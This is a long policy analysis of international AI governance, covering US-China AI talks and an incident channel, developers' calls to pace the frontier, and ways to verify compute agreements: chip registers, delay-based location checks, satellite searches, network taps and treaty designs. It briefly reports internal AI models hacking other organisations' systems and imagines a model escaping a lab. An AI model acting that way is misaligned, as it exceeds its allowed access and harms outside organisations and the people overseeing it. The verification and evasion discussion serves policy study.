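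The Chinese and U.S. texts nearly match. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items. The governments would establish an AI dialogue, hold the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both texts. The White House version schedules the exchange "by" November and calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use this name, but the Chinese text keeps "AI".

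Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. If a model escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese company's network, the published agreement would not clearly oblige Washington to use the channel.

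A list that a Washington think tank drew up shortly before the talks gives a way to measure the result. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed five outcomes:

- an emergency line for AI
- a shared definition of a genuine security threat
- a working group on the speed of AI development, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control
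- a statement by both presidents on the danger of losing control of AI

The governments agreed on the emergency line and set a month for further talks, though not specifically about the speed of development. The published AI passages contain nothing on the other three.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new US chip rule took effect. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows how far apart their public positions were. The next day, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

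AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing this understanding in two ways. The broader version is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the narrower is that no "major military operation" should start without a human. An autonomous drone that attacks a single truck would break the broader version but probably not the narrower one. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It is also unclear from Bessent's reported remarks whether the November exchange took place and whether anyone can use the incident channel yet.

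By December 2026, the revived talks had produced one discussion within the trade negotiations, an agreement to hold more discussions, a promised emergency channel, and an understanding on military AI for which the public evidence is mainly Bessent's own account.

### The developers' request

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. As quoted by the Center for American Progress, the employees warned of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", that is, to control how quickly AI systems take over the work of building better ones.

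The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked into other organisations' systems. Both companies paused training of new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. Anthropic said it wanted, as soon as possible, a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and OpenAI's chief scientist favoured coordinating to slow down when necessary. Neither company adopted a formal pause on its own.

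The five developers with the most compute are all American, so Washington could slow them down without asking any other government, but it hasn't. The developers haven't slowed down together either. Competition law may be one reason, since it can forbid rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. The letter also left open how pacing would work, so a willing government would have had no agreement to sign.

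On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was describing a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and his explanation did not involve any other compute holders.

### Whether two states did better than many

The best direct comparison between few and many states concerns nuclear weapons. In September 2024, about 60 countries at the Seoul conference on military AI called for human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, the United States and China affirmed human control over the decision itself. The larger group's text was broader because it also covered the information a leader would rely on. Using an AI system that wrongly reported incoming missiles could be compatible with the US-China statement, as long as a person then gave the order to fire.

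But most of the countries in Seoul had no nuclear weapons and gave up nothing. China's promise matters more than theirs, and Washington got it in two-party talks. The incident channel also favours small groups, since no summit has created an emergency line between the two countries whose laboratories are most likely to need one. Two-party talks have therefore been better at producing specific arrangements between the states that matter most, though not at producing demanding ones.

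Cooperation went further among states that were not rivals. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU formed a network of government AI safety institutes, which later tested models together. The nine-government pact of November 2026 is also small. According to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, its members will identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. The pact concerns security of supply more than responsible use, but its members could agree on it because China was not involved.

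Besides their own talks, the United States and China both joined four of the eleven agreements in the table: The Hague, Bletchley, the UN resolution and New Delhi. None of these contains anything as specific as the Seoul work on limits for severe risk or the duties in the Council of Europe convention. Either rivalry or group size could explain this, because the four are also larger on average than the other seven. The two countries' own talks are more informative because they combine the strongest rivalry with the smallest possible group. If size were the main obstacle, these talks should be the deepest of all, but they are not.

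The talks produced a nuclear statement in 2024, lapsed, and started again in 2026. The number of parties can't explain these changes, because there were two throughout. A new US administration and the rogue-model incidents of July 2026 are more plausible causes.

### Rivalry and other explanations

Chatham House considers competition between the United States and China the main reason for the deadlock. It argues that Washington has no incentive to restrict its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home, and that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights and training. Both obstacles would remain even if no other country had AI chips. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, likewise thinks that binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He recommends that each country improve safety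 for its own reasons while the two exchange methods of testing for dangerous abilities.

But rivalry alone doesn't prevent agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles while preparing for war with each other, though by then they had similar arsenals. In AI, the United States has a large lead in compute that it wants to keep, and if both stopped now, China would be accepting second place. After Shenzhen, Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

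Asia Society adds a more practical explanation, which is that in both countries the people who know how to test advanced models have little authority, while the officials with authority lack the expertise. The US centre with the most testing expertise has no power over model releases, and in April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days. China has no clearly empowered body for this work. The two presidents can therefore announce a dialogue without having anyone who can turn it into rules. This might also explain why they put AI into trade talks, where negotiators may be tempted to exchange safety promises for chips. Sheehan argues that the United States should walk away if China wants only that exchange.

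The spread of AI could bring the United States and China closer. Asia Society suggests starting with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because neither government wants others to acquire the relevant abilities. The United States and the Soviet Union shared a similar interest when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bessent reportedly planned to discuss keeping powerful models away from non-state groups. The shared interest has limits, however, because restricting access to these models would conflict with China's support for publishing models openly.

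Smaller states may also become more willing to regulate once they have compute. Chatham House observes that many of them are reluctant to support strict rules because they worry about access to advanced AI. A government with its own data centres has less reason to fear that an American or Chinese supplier will punish it for supporting them, although it also gains an industry that may lobby against regulation.

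### What fourteen agreements can show

Nearly all of these agreements require so little that any effect of the number of states could be hard to see. If rivalry already limits every agreement to minor commitments, adding thirty states can't reduce those commitments much further. The number of states might start to matter only after the United States and China had settled their differences and tried to bring in everyone else. The record is therefore good evidence that the number of states is not the main obstacle today, but weak evidence that it would never become one.

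States also chose which subjects to take to which forum. They may bring easy subjects to large summits and keep sensitive ones for private talks, which would make small groups look less successful than they are. Talks that failed before anyone announced them aren't in the table.

The fourteen agreements are also not independent tests, because the same two governments made three of them and many of the same countries signed most of the others. The only treaty is among the seven agreements that the United States and China did not both join, but chance alone would put it there half the time.

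A much better test of whether coordination becomes harder as compute spreads would be a demanding agreement that the United States and China both accepted and a state with less compute then blocked. AI diplomacy has not yet produced such a case.

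## Technical tests of verification and how its burden grows

No AI agreement yet provides for inspections, but engineers have begun to design and build what inspectors would need. Their work suggests that checking the chips governments have reported takes only slightly more effort when the same chips are spread over more countries. Finding unreported chips and deciding what an odd result means are much harder, and the difficulty of both depends on how many governments have to cooperate.

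*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions: whether a state's reports of its AI work are true, whether that work follows the rules, whether its known data centres also do unreported work, and whether it has AI chips in unreported places. A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering, so good answers to the other three hardly help. The paper covers only rules about work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, because policing small uses of AI could mean intruding on ordinary computers.

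### Registering chips and confirming where they are

Inspectors can tell that chips are missing only if they know how many there should be. The simplest scheme registers each AI chip when it leaves the factory and has its owners report every sale and move until it is destroyed. This looks feasible for new chips because few companies make them, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory they use. *How to Catch a GPU* judges tracking from the factory to be technically sufficient, partly because governments could stop production if it failed. That judgement leaves out politics and commerce, which would make stopping production extremely hard.

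Chips sold before the register existed are a bigger problem. Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to specific companies, and *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that around a million would remain unaccounted for after further research. If those chips are about as fast as H100s, there are ten times as many as a month-long training run at 10²⁶ FLOP needs, although they may belong to many owners.

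A register records where a chip should be. To confirm that it is there, a trusted server at a known location can send the chip a message and time the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key that identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most

300 × *t* / 2 km

away. A reply that reaches Singapore within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 km, which fits a data centre in Kuala Lumpur and rules out Shanghai. A slow reply proves little, since busy networks also cause delays.

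Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that a rudimentary version of the method has worked on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own version for its newer Blackwell chips. They expect the method to be usable in about a year. The software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is very little compared with the price of the chips. But the method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it would not detect theft in transit, and a skilled adversary might distort the timing or take over a server.

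The chip industry has been less confident in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" while opposing the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require exported chips to have safeguards against diversion. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The committee version of the bill, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the US government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which fits Avellar and Grunewald's estimate.

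### Visiting declared sites

Inspectors can also check sites in person. Scher and Thiergart (2025) surveyed verification methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit which holds that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the survey, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately, while chips that securely report on themselves would need better protection against tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as ready to use, but says they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

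Inspectors can be fooled. In the Supermicro smuggling case, US prosecutors allege that after the real servers had gone to China, the defendants filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. A better check is to switch a machine on and have its chips sign a message, which a dummy can't do.

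Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors could sometimes check chips without visiting the data centre. The inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Nobody uses this method for export controls yet, but Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective and think governments could introduce it within about a year. It would add little work for a data centre, because technicians already replace chips that break. Live video tours are also cheaper than visits, but the owner might show inspectors an AI-generated video instead of the real building.

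### Looking for undeclared sites

A large AI data centre is difficult to hide from satellites because it must get rid of so much heat. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It may occupy only 2,000 square metres, yet it needs the kind of cooling towers normally found beside much larger buildings. In a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

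| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | What an observer can see from outside | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling equipment | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 80 years |

The times in the table use the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. They show that satellites are much more useful for enforcing a high cap than a low one. A hidden site too small for satellites to recognise would take years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could reach 10²⁴ in a month. This assumes that the owner hasn't tried to disguise the site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out if someone is actively hiding them, though it notes that there is very little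 research on this.

Electricity records are of limited use in identifying data centres. A 10-megawatt data centre uses power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency miners and paper mills. Worldwide, between 335 and 1,325 data centres exceed 10 megawatts and between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts, so extending the search to smaller facilities adds many legitimate sites to check.

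The people who work on a secret project may be easier to find than the building that houses it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies as three of their six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. These methods need little new technology, so governments could introduce them at short notice. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each person on a project that size independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%, compared with 18% for a team of 20. A government could choose a small, loyal team, and such a team would become more capable as AI took over more of the engineering.

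### Training spread over many small sites

Developers can also divide a training run among several data centres. MIRI notes that monitoring only large sites would give cheaters a reason to split their runs this way. Slow connections between sites currently make such training less efficient. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that this disadvantage will almost disappear. In that case, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, and they would learn little from satellite images about most of the sites that mattered.

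A violator who needs 100,000 chips needs the same number whether they are in one building or many, so a register that tracks each chip from the factory remains useful. Baker and colleagues make the same point about whistleblowers. More sites also mean more landlords and technicians who might notice something. If a run used 100 small sites and each independently had a 3% chance of discovery, there would be a 95% chance of at least one being found, though that might not lead to the others.

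Distributed training therefore seriously limits searches for buildings, but limits chip tracking less. It would seriously limit both if developers could train dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, which nobody proposes to register. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, finding hidden sites is the first part of verification that would fail as dangerous abilities come to need less compute.

### Checking a computation without seeing the secrets

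Inspectors also need to know what the chips at a declared site are computing. They could find out by copying the operator's records, but this would also give them the model's weights. The law and security publication Lawfare describes a method in which the operator runs an agreed program on its private data, and the inspectors receive only the result and proof that the right program ran on the right data. Baker and colleagues' remaining three layers are different ways of providing that proof.

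The proof could come from the AI chips themselves. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software, and that software could make the chip keep a signed log of its work. Another feature, Confidential Computing, shields data from everyone except an approved program. Several chip designers, including Nvidia and Huawei, have introduced or announced versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried it in confidential safety tests with Anthropic. This approach gives the most detailed view of what a chip did. But states would have to trust it to withstand rivals with excellent hackers, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Engineers often can't repair such flaws in finished hardware, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

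Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems, because their makers can design them for security alone and add them to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes network taps, which are devices that read the data passing through a cable.

1. Inspectors put taps on every cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world.
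2. The taps turn the data into hashes, which are short digital fingerprints. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.
3. The inspectors receive the hashes while the operator keeps the data.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. The operator can't substitute other data, because the hashes wouldn't match.
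5. A sealed computing facility checks the data, for example by running the same work again, and releases only the verdict.

Running the work again to check it is hard because AI chips round off numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) reports reproducing the results of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, exactly by recording details such as how many requests the chips handled together. The method was not yet fast. The complete system is meant to be something governments could install within weeks or months for less than 10% of the cost of the AI hardware, ideally less than 1%. These are targets in a working draft, and parts of the design, such as reading data from the fastest cables cheaply, still need testing.

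Other devices measure electricity use or heat and compare it with the work the operator reported. These sensors are simpler but less precise, and the imprecision matters most for countries with many chips. If inspectors can estimate a country's computing to within 5%, a country with 2 million chips could leave the work of 100,000 unreported, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a month. A country with 50,000 chips could leave out the work of only 2,500, which would need more than three years for the same run.

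### A data centre that rivals can both trust

The sealed facility in the last step has to satisfy both governments. The inspected state worries that it will leak secrets, and the inspecting state worries that it will give a false verdict. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting state could supply and guard the computers, while the inspected state guards the building around them and controls everything that leaves, including radio signals.

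Cankaya proposes using at least three sets of computers, including one that the inspected state trusts, one that the inspecting state trusts and one from a third party. Every set would receive the same data, and the system would release a result only if all their answers matched. An attacker would have to corrupt every set in the same way to falsify a verdict undetected.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the facility unnecessary. They show that a computation had a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it. In one test that Cankaya cites, a single A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass of about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) through a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass itself should take less than half a second, so the proof took nearly two thousand times as long. Proofs this slow may be tolerable for a few random samples of a data centre's work,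 but not for all of it.

### How soon the methods could be ready

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computing but probably could within a few years with serious effort. They expect much less progress in verifying rules about AI-enabled weapons, because governments will not want outsiders to examine the weapons. Agreements to pool AI resources or share knowledge of AI risks are already about as easy to verify as similar deals in other fields.

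| Method | What exists in 2026 | What is missing | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks by reply time | A prototype on H100s; Nvidia is developing a version | A network of servers and protection against tampering | About a year |
| Visits to declared sites | Inspections already in use for export controls | Enough inspectors and the right to enter | Almost immediately |
| Random returns of chips | A proposal that uses ordinary shipping | A shared register | About a year |
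| Satellite search | Reliable recognition of large sites in one small test | A way to find small or disguised sites | Now for large sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Long experience in other fields | Evidence that they work against a determined state | At short notice |
| Logs kept by AI chips | Commercial security features with known weaknesses | Chips that rival states can trust | Longer than the other methods, possibly after replacing chips |
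| Network taps, sensors and re-running of samples | Designs, small experiments and a pilot under construction | Full-scale trials against skilled attackers | A few years with serious effort |
| Jointly trusted data centre | Designs | A working facility that rivals accept | A few years with serious effort |

The first pilots are under way, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published in summer 2026, describes two of them. Amodo, an engineering firm, is combining network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates racks of H100s on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its findings, including failures. Amodo sells this kind of engineering, which gives it a reason to be optimistic, and its account gives no results from either pilot. A system that works on one rack would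 still have to work across hundreds of thousands of chips.

Researchers from the US and China, the two countries that matter most, have started to work on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The paper shows that Chinese and Western experts can agree on what to study, but it doesn't commit either government to admit inspectors.

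### How many chips inspectors have to check

A sampling calculation shows what happens to the work at declared sites as more states acquire compute. Suppose that a state has registered *N* chips and has secretly diverted *D* of them. An inspector picks a chip from the register at random and asks to see it. The chance that it is still there is 1 − *D*/*N*, and the chance that *k* such checks all miss the diversion is

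(1 − *D*/*N*)*ᵏ*.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need enough checks to bring this below 5%.

| Registered chips | Share missing if 10,000 are gone | Checks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 20% | 14 |
| 500,000 | 2% | 149 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | About 3,000 |

A small state with 50,000 chips can't divert 10,000 without leaving an obvious gap, so inspectors could check it in a morning. The number of checks is roughly 3*N*/*D*, where *N* is the number of chips a state holds and *D* is the number diverted, so the worldwide total depends on how many chips there are and hardly at all on how many states hold them. If 200 states had 50,000 chips each, inspectors would need 14 checks per state, or 2,800 in total, slightly fewer than for one state with all 10 million.

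Inspectors do have to travel more when chips are spread across more states. Suppose, for illustration, that an inspector can check 50 chips a day and needs two days to travel to each site. If the 10 million chips were in 100 data centres in one country, the work would take about 260 days. If they were in 200 countries with one data centre each, it would take about 460 days, or roughly a year's work for two people. Even if the true totals were ten times higher, the cost of inspection would be negligible compared with the cost of 10 million chips.

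Stricter rules add more work than extra states do. To find a diversion of 1,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, inspectors would need 149 checks in the small state and about 30,000 in the large one. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every fake, and the number of checks would double if dummy servers fooled them half the time.

Honest mistakes are a bigger complication. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips in which technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. If owners updated the register only once a year, almost that share of the listed chips could be missing because of repairs just before an update. In a sample of 3,000 from the large fleet, inspectors would find about 13 chips missing because of repairs and only 3 because of a diversion. To tell the two apart from the number of missing chips alone, inspectors would need roughly 54,000 checks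 to catch 95% of diversions while wrongly accusing an honest state only 5% of the time.

In the small fleet, inspectors could ignore one missing chip and investigate only if they found two. This would take 22 checks instead of 14, and an honest owner would face an investigation about 0.4% of the time. The United States and China, which have the largest fleets, would therefore need much better records than a new compute holder. They could solve most of the problem by reporting repairs promptly and keeping the broken chips for inspection.

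### Where extra governments add to the burden

The search for undeclared sites grows differently, because a hidden data centre could be in a country that has reported no chips. Satellites can photograph every country without permission, so another compute holder hardly changes that part of the work. But someone then has to visit the suspicious buildings. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that need little or no access from those the suspected state must approve, and most ways of following up a satellite image belong to the second group. Even obtaining electricity records requires help from local power companies.

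If inspectors needed to enter suspicious buildings in thirty countries, and each government independently had a 95% chance of admitting them promptly, all thirty would do so 21% of the time. With two countries, both would do so 90% of the time. A refusal doesn't prove guilt, as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the late 1990s showed. But if inspectors treat refusals as harmless, a guilty government can refuse without consequence.

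Baker and colleagues say that every state hosting large-scale AI compute would need to commit to the rules, because any such state could break them itself or rent its chips to a state that had promised restraint. This supports the argument that new compute holders become new parties to the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that the cost of enforcement will rise with the number of actors able to commit a violation.

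Trusting the equipment could also become harder. In Cankaya's design, three sets of computers must agree before releasing a verdict. If each set had a 1% chance of a faulty answer, about 3% of verdicts would fail, rising to 26% if thirty states each insisted on supplying its own set. Members could avoid this by accepting a few sets that several of them trust. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that a state with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States.

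Disputes may add the most to the burden of verification, and engineers can do least about them. A hash that doesn't match could mean that an operator cheated, that a stray particle changed one bit of memory, or that the checking software has a bug. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if every error counted as a violation, but that a cheat could blame technical faults if no error counted. The parties would need to agree in advance on a procedure in which the inspected state reveals more and more until everyone knows the cause.

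Renting compute across borders complicates such disputes. If inspectors found a forbidden training run in Malaysia, the customer might be Chinese and the operator American, and each government could blame another. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, so that failing to report one would itself suggest complicity. Few cases would involve a third government if there were only two compute holders, but many could if there were thirty.

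Verification is easier in one respect in states that are new to large-scale compute, because much of their equipment is not yet in place. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends starting with an incomplete system whose gaps governments can close quickly once they have the political will. A country building its first large data centre could let inspectors see the plans, watch the construction and register each chip on arrival, which is much easier than searching a finished building for hidden rooms or reconstructing years of sales records.

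## Institutional designs for a world with many compute holders

Plans for governing AI internationally deal with the spread of compute in one of two ways. Some leave the main decisions to a few states, so a new compute holder has to comply with them but can't block them. Others bring new holders in and try to make membership worth more to them than staying out. No government has adopted any of the designs in the table, so the last column is a judgement about how each would work.

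| Design | Who has to join | What someone checks | What happens to outsiders | Effect of going from two compute holders to thirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China core | The United States and China, later everyone with chips | All but the smallest AI clusters, and medium-sized training runs | No AI chips, then sanctions | More to inspect, but no new vetoes |
| Treaty among chip suppliers | Five states | Buyers' AI rules and where the chips go | They can't import the best chips | Small, unless newcomers make chips |
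| Renting instead of exporting | States that host the data centres | What customers do with the chips | No access | More customers, few new holders |
| Inspectorate on the nuclear model | States with frontier developers | Developers' safety practices, later data centres | Little, unless suppliers back it | More sites to visit, with one body to do it |
| Certification of countries | Several large markets | Whether national regulators do their job | They lose customers and perhaps chips | More regulators to assess, but a stronger reason to join |
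| Joint development | A group of middle powers | Only the group's own work | They carry on as before | One new developer in place of several |

### Two states in charge

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an executive council made up of the United States and China sets policy, funds the organisation and appoints the head of a technical body that coordinates monitoring. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The two powers may add members to the council later.

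Ordinary members have many duties but no vote. Within 120 days, each must find every cluster on its territory with more than 16 H100-equivalents, move the chips to declared facilities and hand over a list of them. It must then update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

A small council can reach decisions much more easily. If each member independently supports 90% of proposals, a council of two would unanimously approve 81% of them and a council of ten would approve 35%. Having thirty compute holders would therefore not slow the council down as long as the newcomers stayed off it. But Scher and colleagues expect that states with real leverage over AI may get seats, and they leave that decision to the negotiators.

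The inspections could become a bottleneck instead. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be on site and give written approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s can do a run of that size in about a week. If a thousandth of the compute running at the end of 2025 went into runs just above the threshold, the inspectors would have about 50,000 runs a year to approve, or nearly 140 a day. The number of runs depends on total compute and hardly at all on how many states have it, although more sites would mean more travel. The technical body can exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical AI and self-driving cars, and would probably have to do so often.

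Non-members can't get AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If they work on something dangerous anyway, members can impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project by other means. This threat works only while two rivals agree to carry it out. The council also has to approve surprise inspections, so either rival could apparently protect an ally by refusing, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services.

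### The chips two states would miss

About 82% of the AI compute that Epoch AI has traced since 2022 is in the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At that share, a treaty between the two countries would leave out about 3.6 million of them, or about 2.9 million if we count only the roughly 16 million that were already running.

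The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 160,000 H100s could complete it in three months. The table shows how many such runs the remaining chips could do at once, under different ways of counting what a treaty covers.

| Chips that the treaty covers | Share left out | Chips left out | Runs the size of Grok 4's at once |
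|---|---|---|---|
| Those of five American companies and all Chinese companies | 24% | 4.8 million | 30 |
| Those in the United States and China | 18% | 3.6 million | 22 |
| Those in China or within reach of US law anywhere | 5% | 1 million | 6 |
| All but 160,000 | 0.8% | 160,000 | 1 |

The first row adds Epoch AI's estimates of the shares of world compute owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (71%) and by Chinese companies (about 5%). The total understates what the US and Chinese governments could reach, because many of the other owners are also American. The third row uses the earlier, unreliable estimate of how many foreign data centres American companies operate.

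Even so, the rows all support the main point. Even a treaty that covered 95% of the world's chips would leave enough for six frontier runs. For the same reason, Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not only from their share. The problem is far worse under their much lower cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 80 H100s could reach in a year.

These figures are almost a year old, and the stock has grown quickly since. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026. Of the 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025, about 13 million were sold in 2025. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times as high as in 2025, in line with the recent trend, the total would reach about 53 million by the end of 2026, with 9.6 million outside the two countries.

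Frontier runs have also grown about fivefold a year. On that trend, a run at the end of 2026 would be roughly ten times the size of Grok 4's and would need 1.6 million H100s for three months. The chips outside the treaty could support six such runs, or about sixty the size of Grok 4's. A treaty meant to keep outsiders away from the frontier would therefore miss fewer runs than it did a year earlier, while a treaty with a fixed cap would miss more.

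The 3.6 million outside chips belong to many owners who already use them, so nobody could put them all to work on forbidden training. But a violator would need only one large site. Until February 2025, a data centre with 160,000 H100-equivalents would have been the biggest in the world. That month, by Epoch AI's count, xAI's Colossus 1 reached 200,000, and by June the record was 300,000. A data centre that only the leader can build becomes an ordinary large project within a few years, so a two-state treaty has about that long to bring in the other states.

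### A treaty among chip suppliers

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes controlling AI chips where they are made. The Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would require only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to take part, because together they make the chips and the equipment used to produce them. Many steps in making AI chips depend on just one to three companies worldwide, whereas 6 to 59 companies can make each of the civilian goods with nuclear uses that suppliers control.

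A buyer would first set up its own rules for frontier AI. An international inspectorate would confirm that the rules meet a common standard, and the five suppliers would then allow large shipments. If the buyer stopped enforcing its rules, the shipments would stop until it complied again. The suppliers would also keep a register of who has the chips, which Belfield thinks could start with reports from just six companies.

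This design works well with thirty holders as long as the new ones buy their chips and don't make them. Buyers have to replace their chips every few years, so each new buyer is another state that would be hurt by losing access to new chips. World compute tripled in 2025. If that growth continued, a state with 1% of world compute that lost access to new chips would have about 0.3% after a year and 0.1% after two.

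A state denied new chips could still use its old ones. One percent of the global stock at the end of 2025 was 200,000 H100-equivalents, which would remain enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's even as other countries advanced. Denying new chips is therefore a good way to keep a state from the frontier, but it does a poor job of enforcing a fixed limit.

Belfield expects critics to say that the agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unfairly divides states into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. Belfield replies that export controls already create this divide, and that the agreement would at least give excluded states a way back in. This is a good answer for China, which the controls keep from the best chips, but a weaker one for Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which can already buy them under licence and would face a new condition.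 The two Gulf states might accept that condition more readily if the same inspectorate also examined the suppliers, and if buyers had seats on its board.

A cartel also gives its customers a reason to make their own chips. Belfield replies that export controls have already given China that reason, and that China is still years from succeeding. But even a small output from Huawei may be enough to weaken the agreement. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce at most 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia supplied half of the 33 million H100-equivalents that the trend implies for that year, Huawei could produce up to 660,000, enough for four training runs the size of Grok 4's. China will probably keep nearly all of them, but if it ever sold a few hundred thousand a year to states that the suppliers had turned away, the agreement would lose much of its force.

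### Renting chips instead of exporting them

Suppliers could also keep the chips on their own territory and rent out access to them. A supplier can then identify its customers and cut them off without having to recover any hardware. Scher and colleagues include a mild form of this, in which owners of small clusters move them into a monitored data centre and continue to use them remotely. With renting, thirty states could use advanced AI even if only two held the chips.

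States have good reasons not to rent compute from a foreign host. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that a foreign provider could tamper with a customer's models, fail to protect its data, or cut off its access in a political dispute. Renting is also expensive. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, an H100 costs about $26,000 a year to rent, nearly as much as the $30,000 it costs to buy. An owner also has to pay for power and a building, but buying would still be cheaper for a state that wants chips for four or five years, unless the host offered a large discount.

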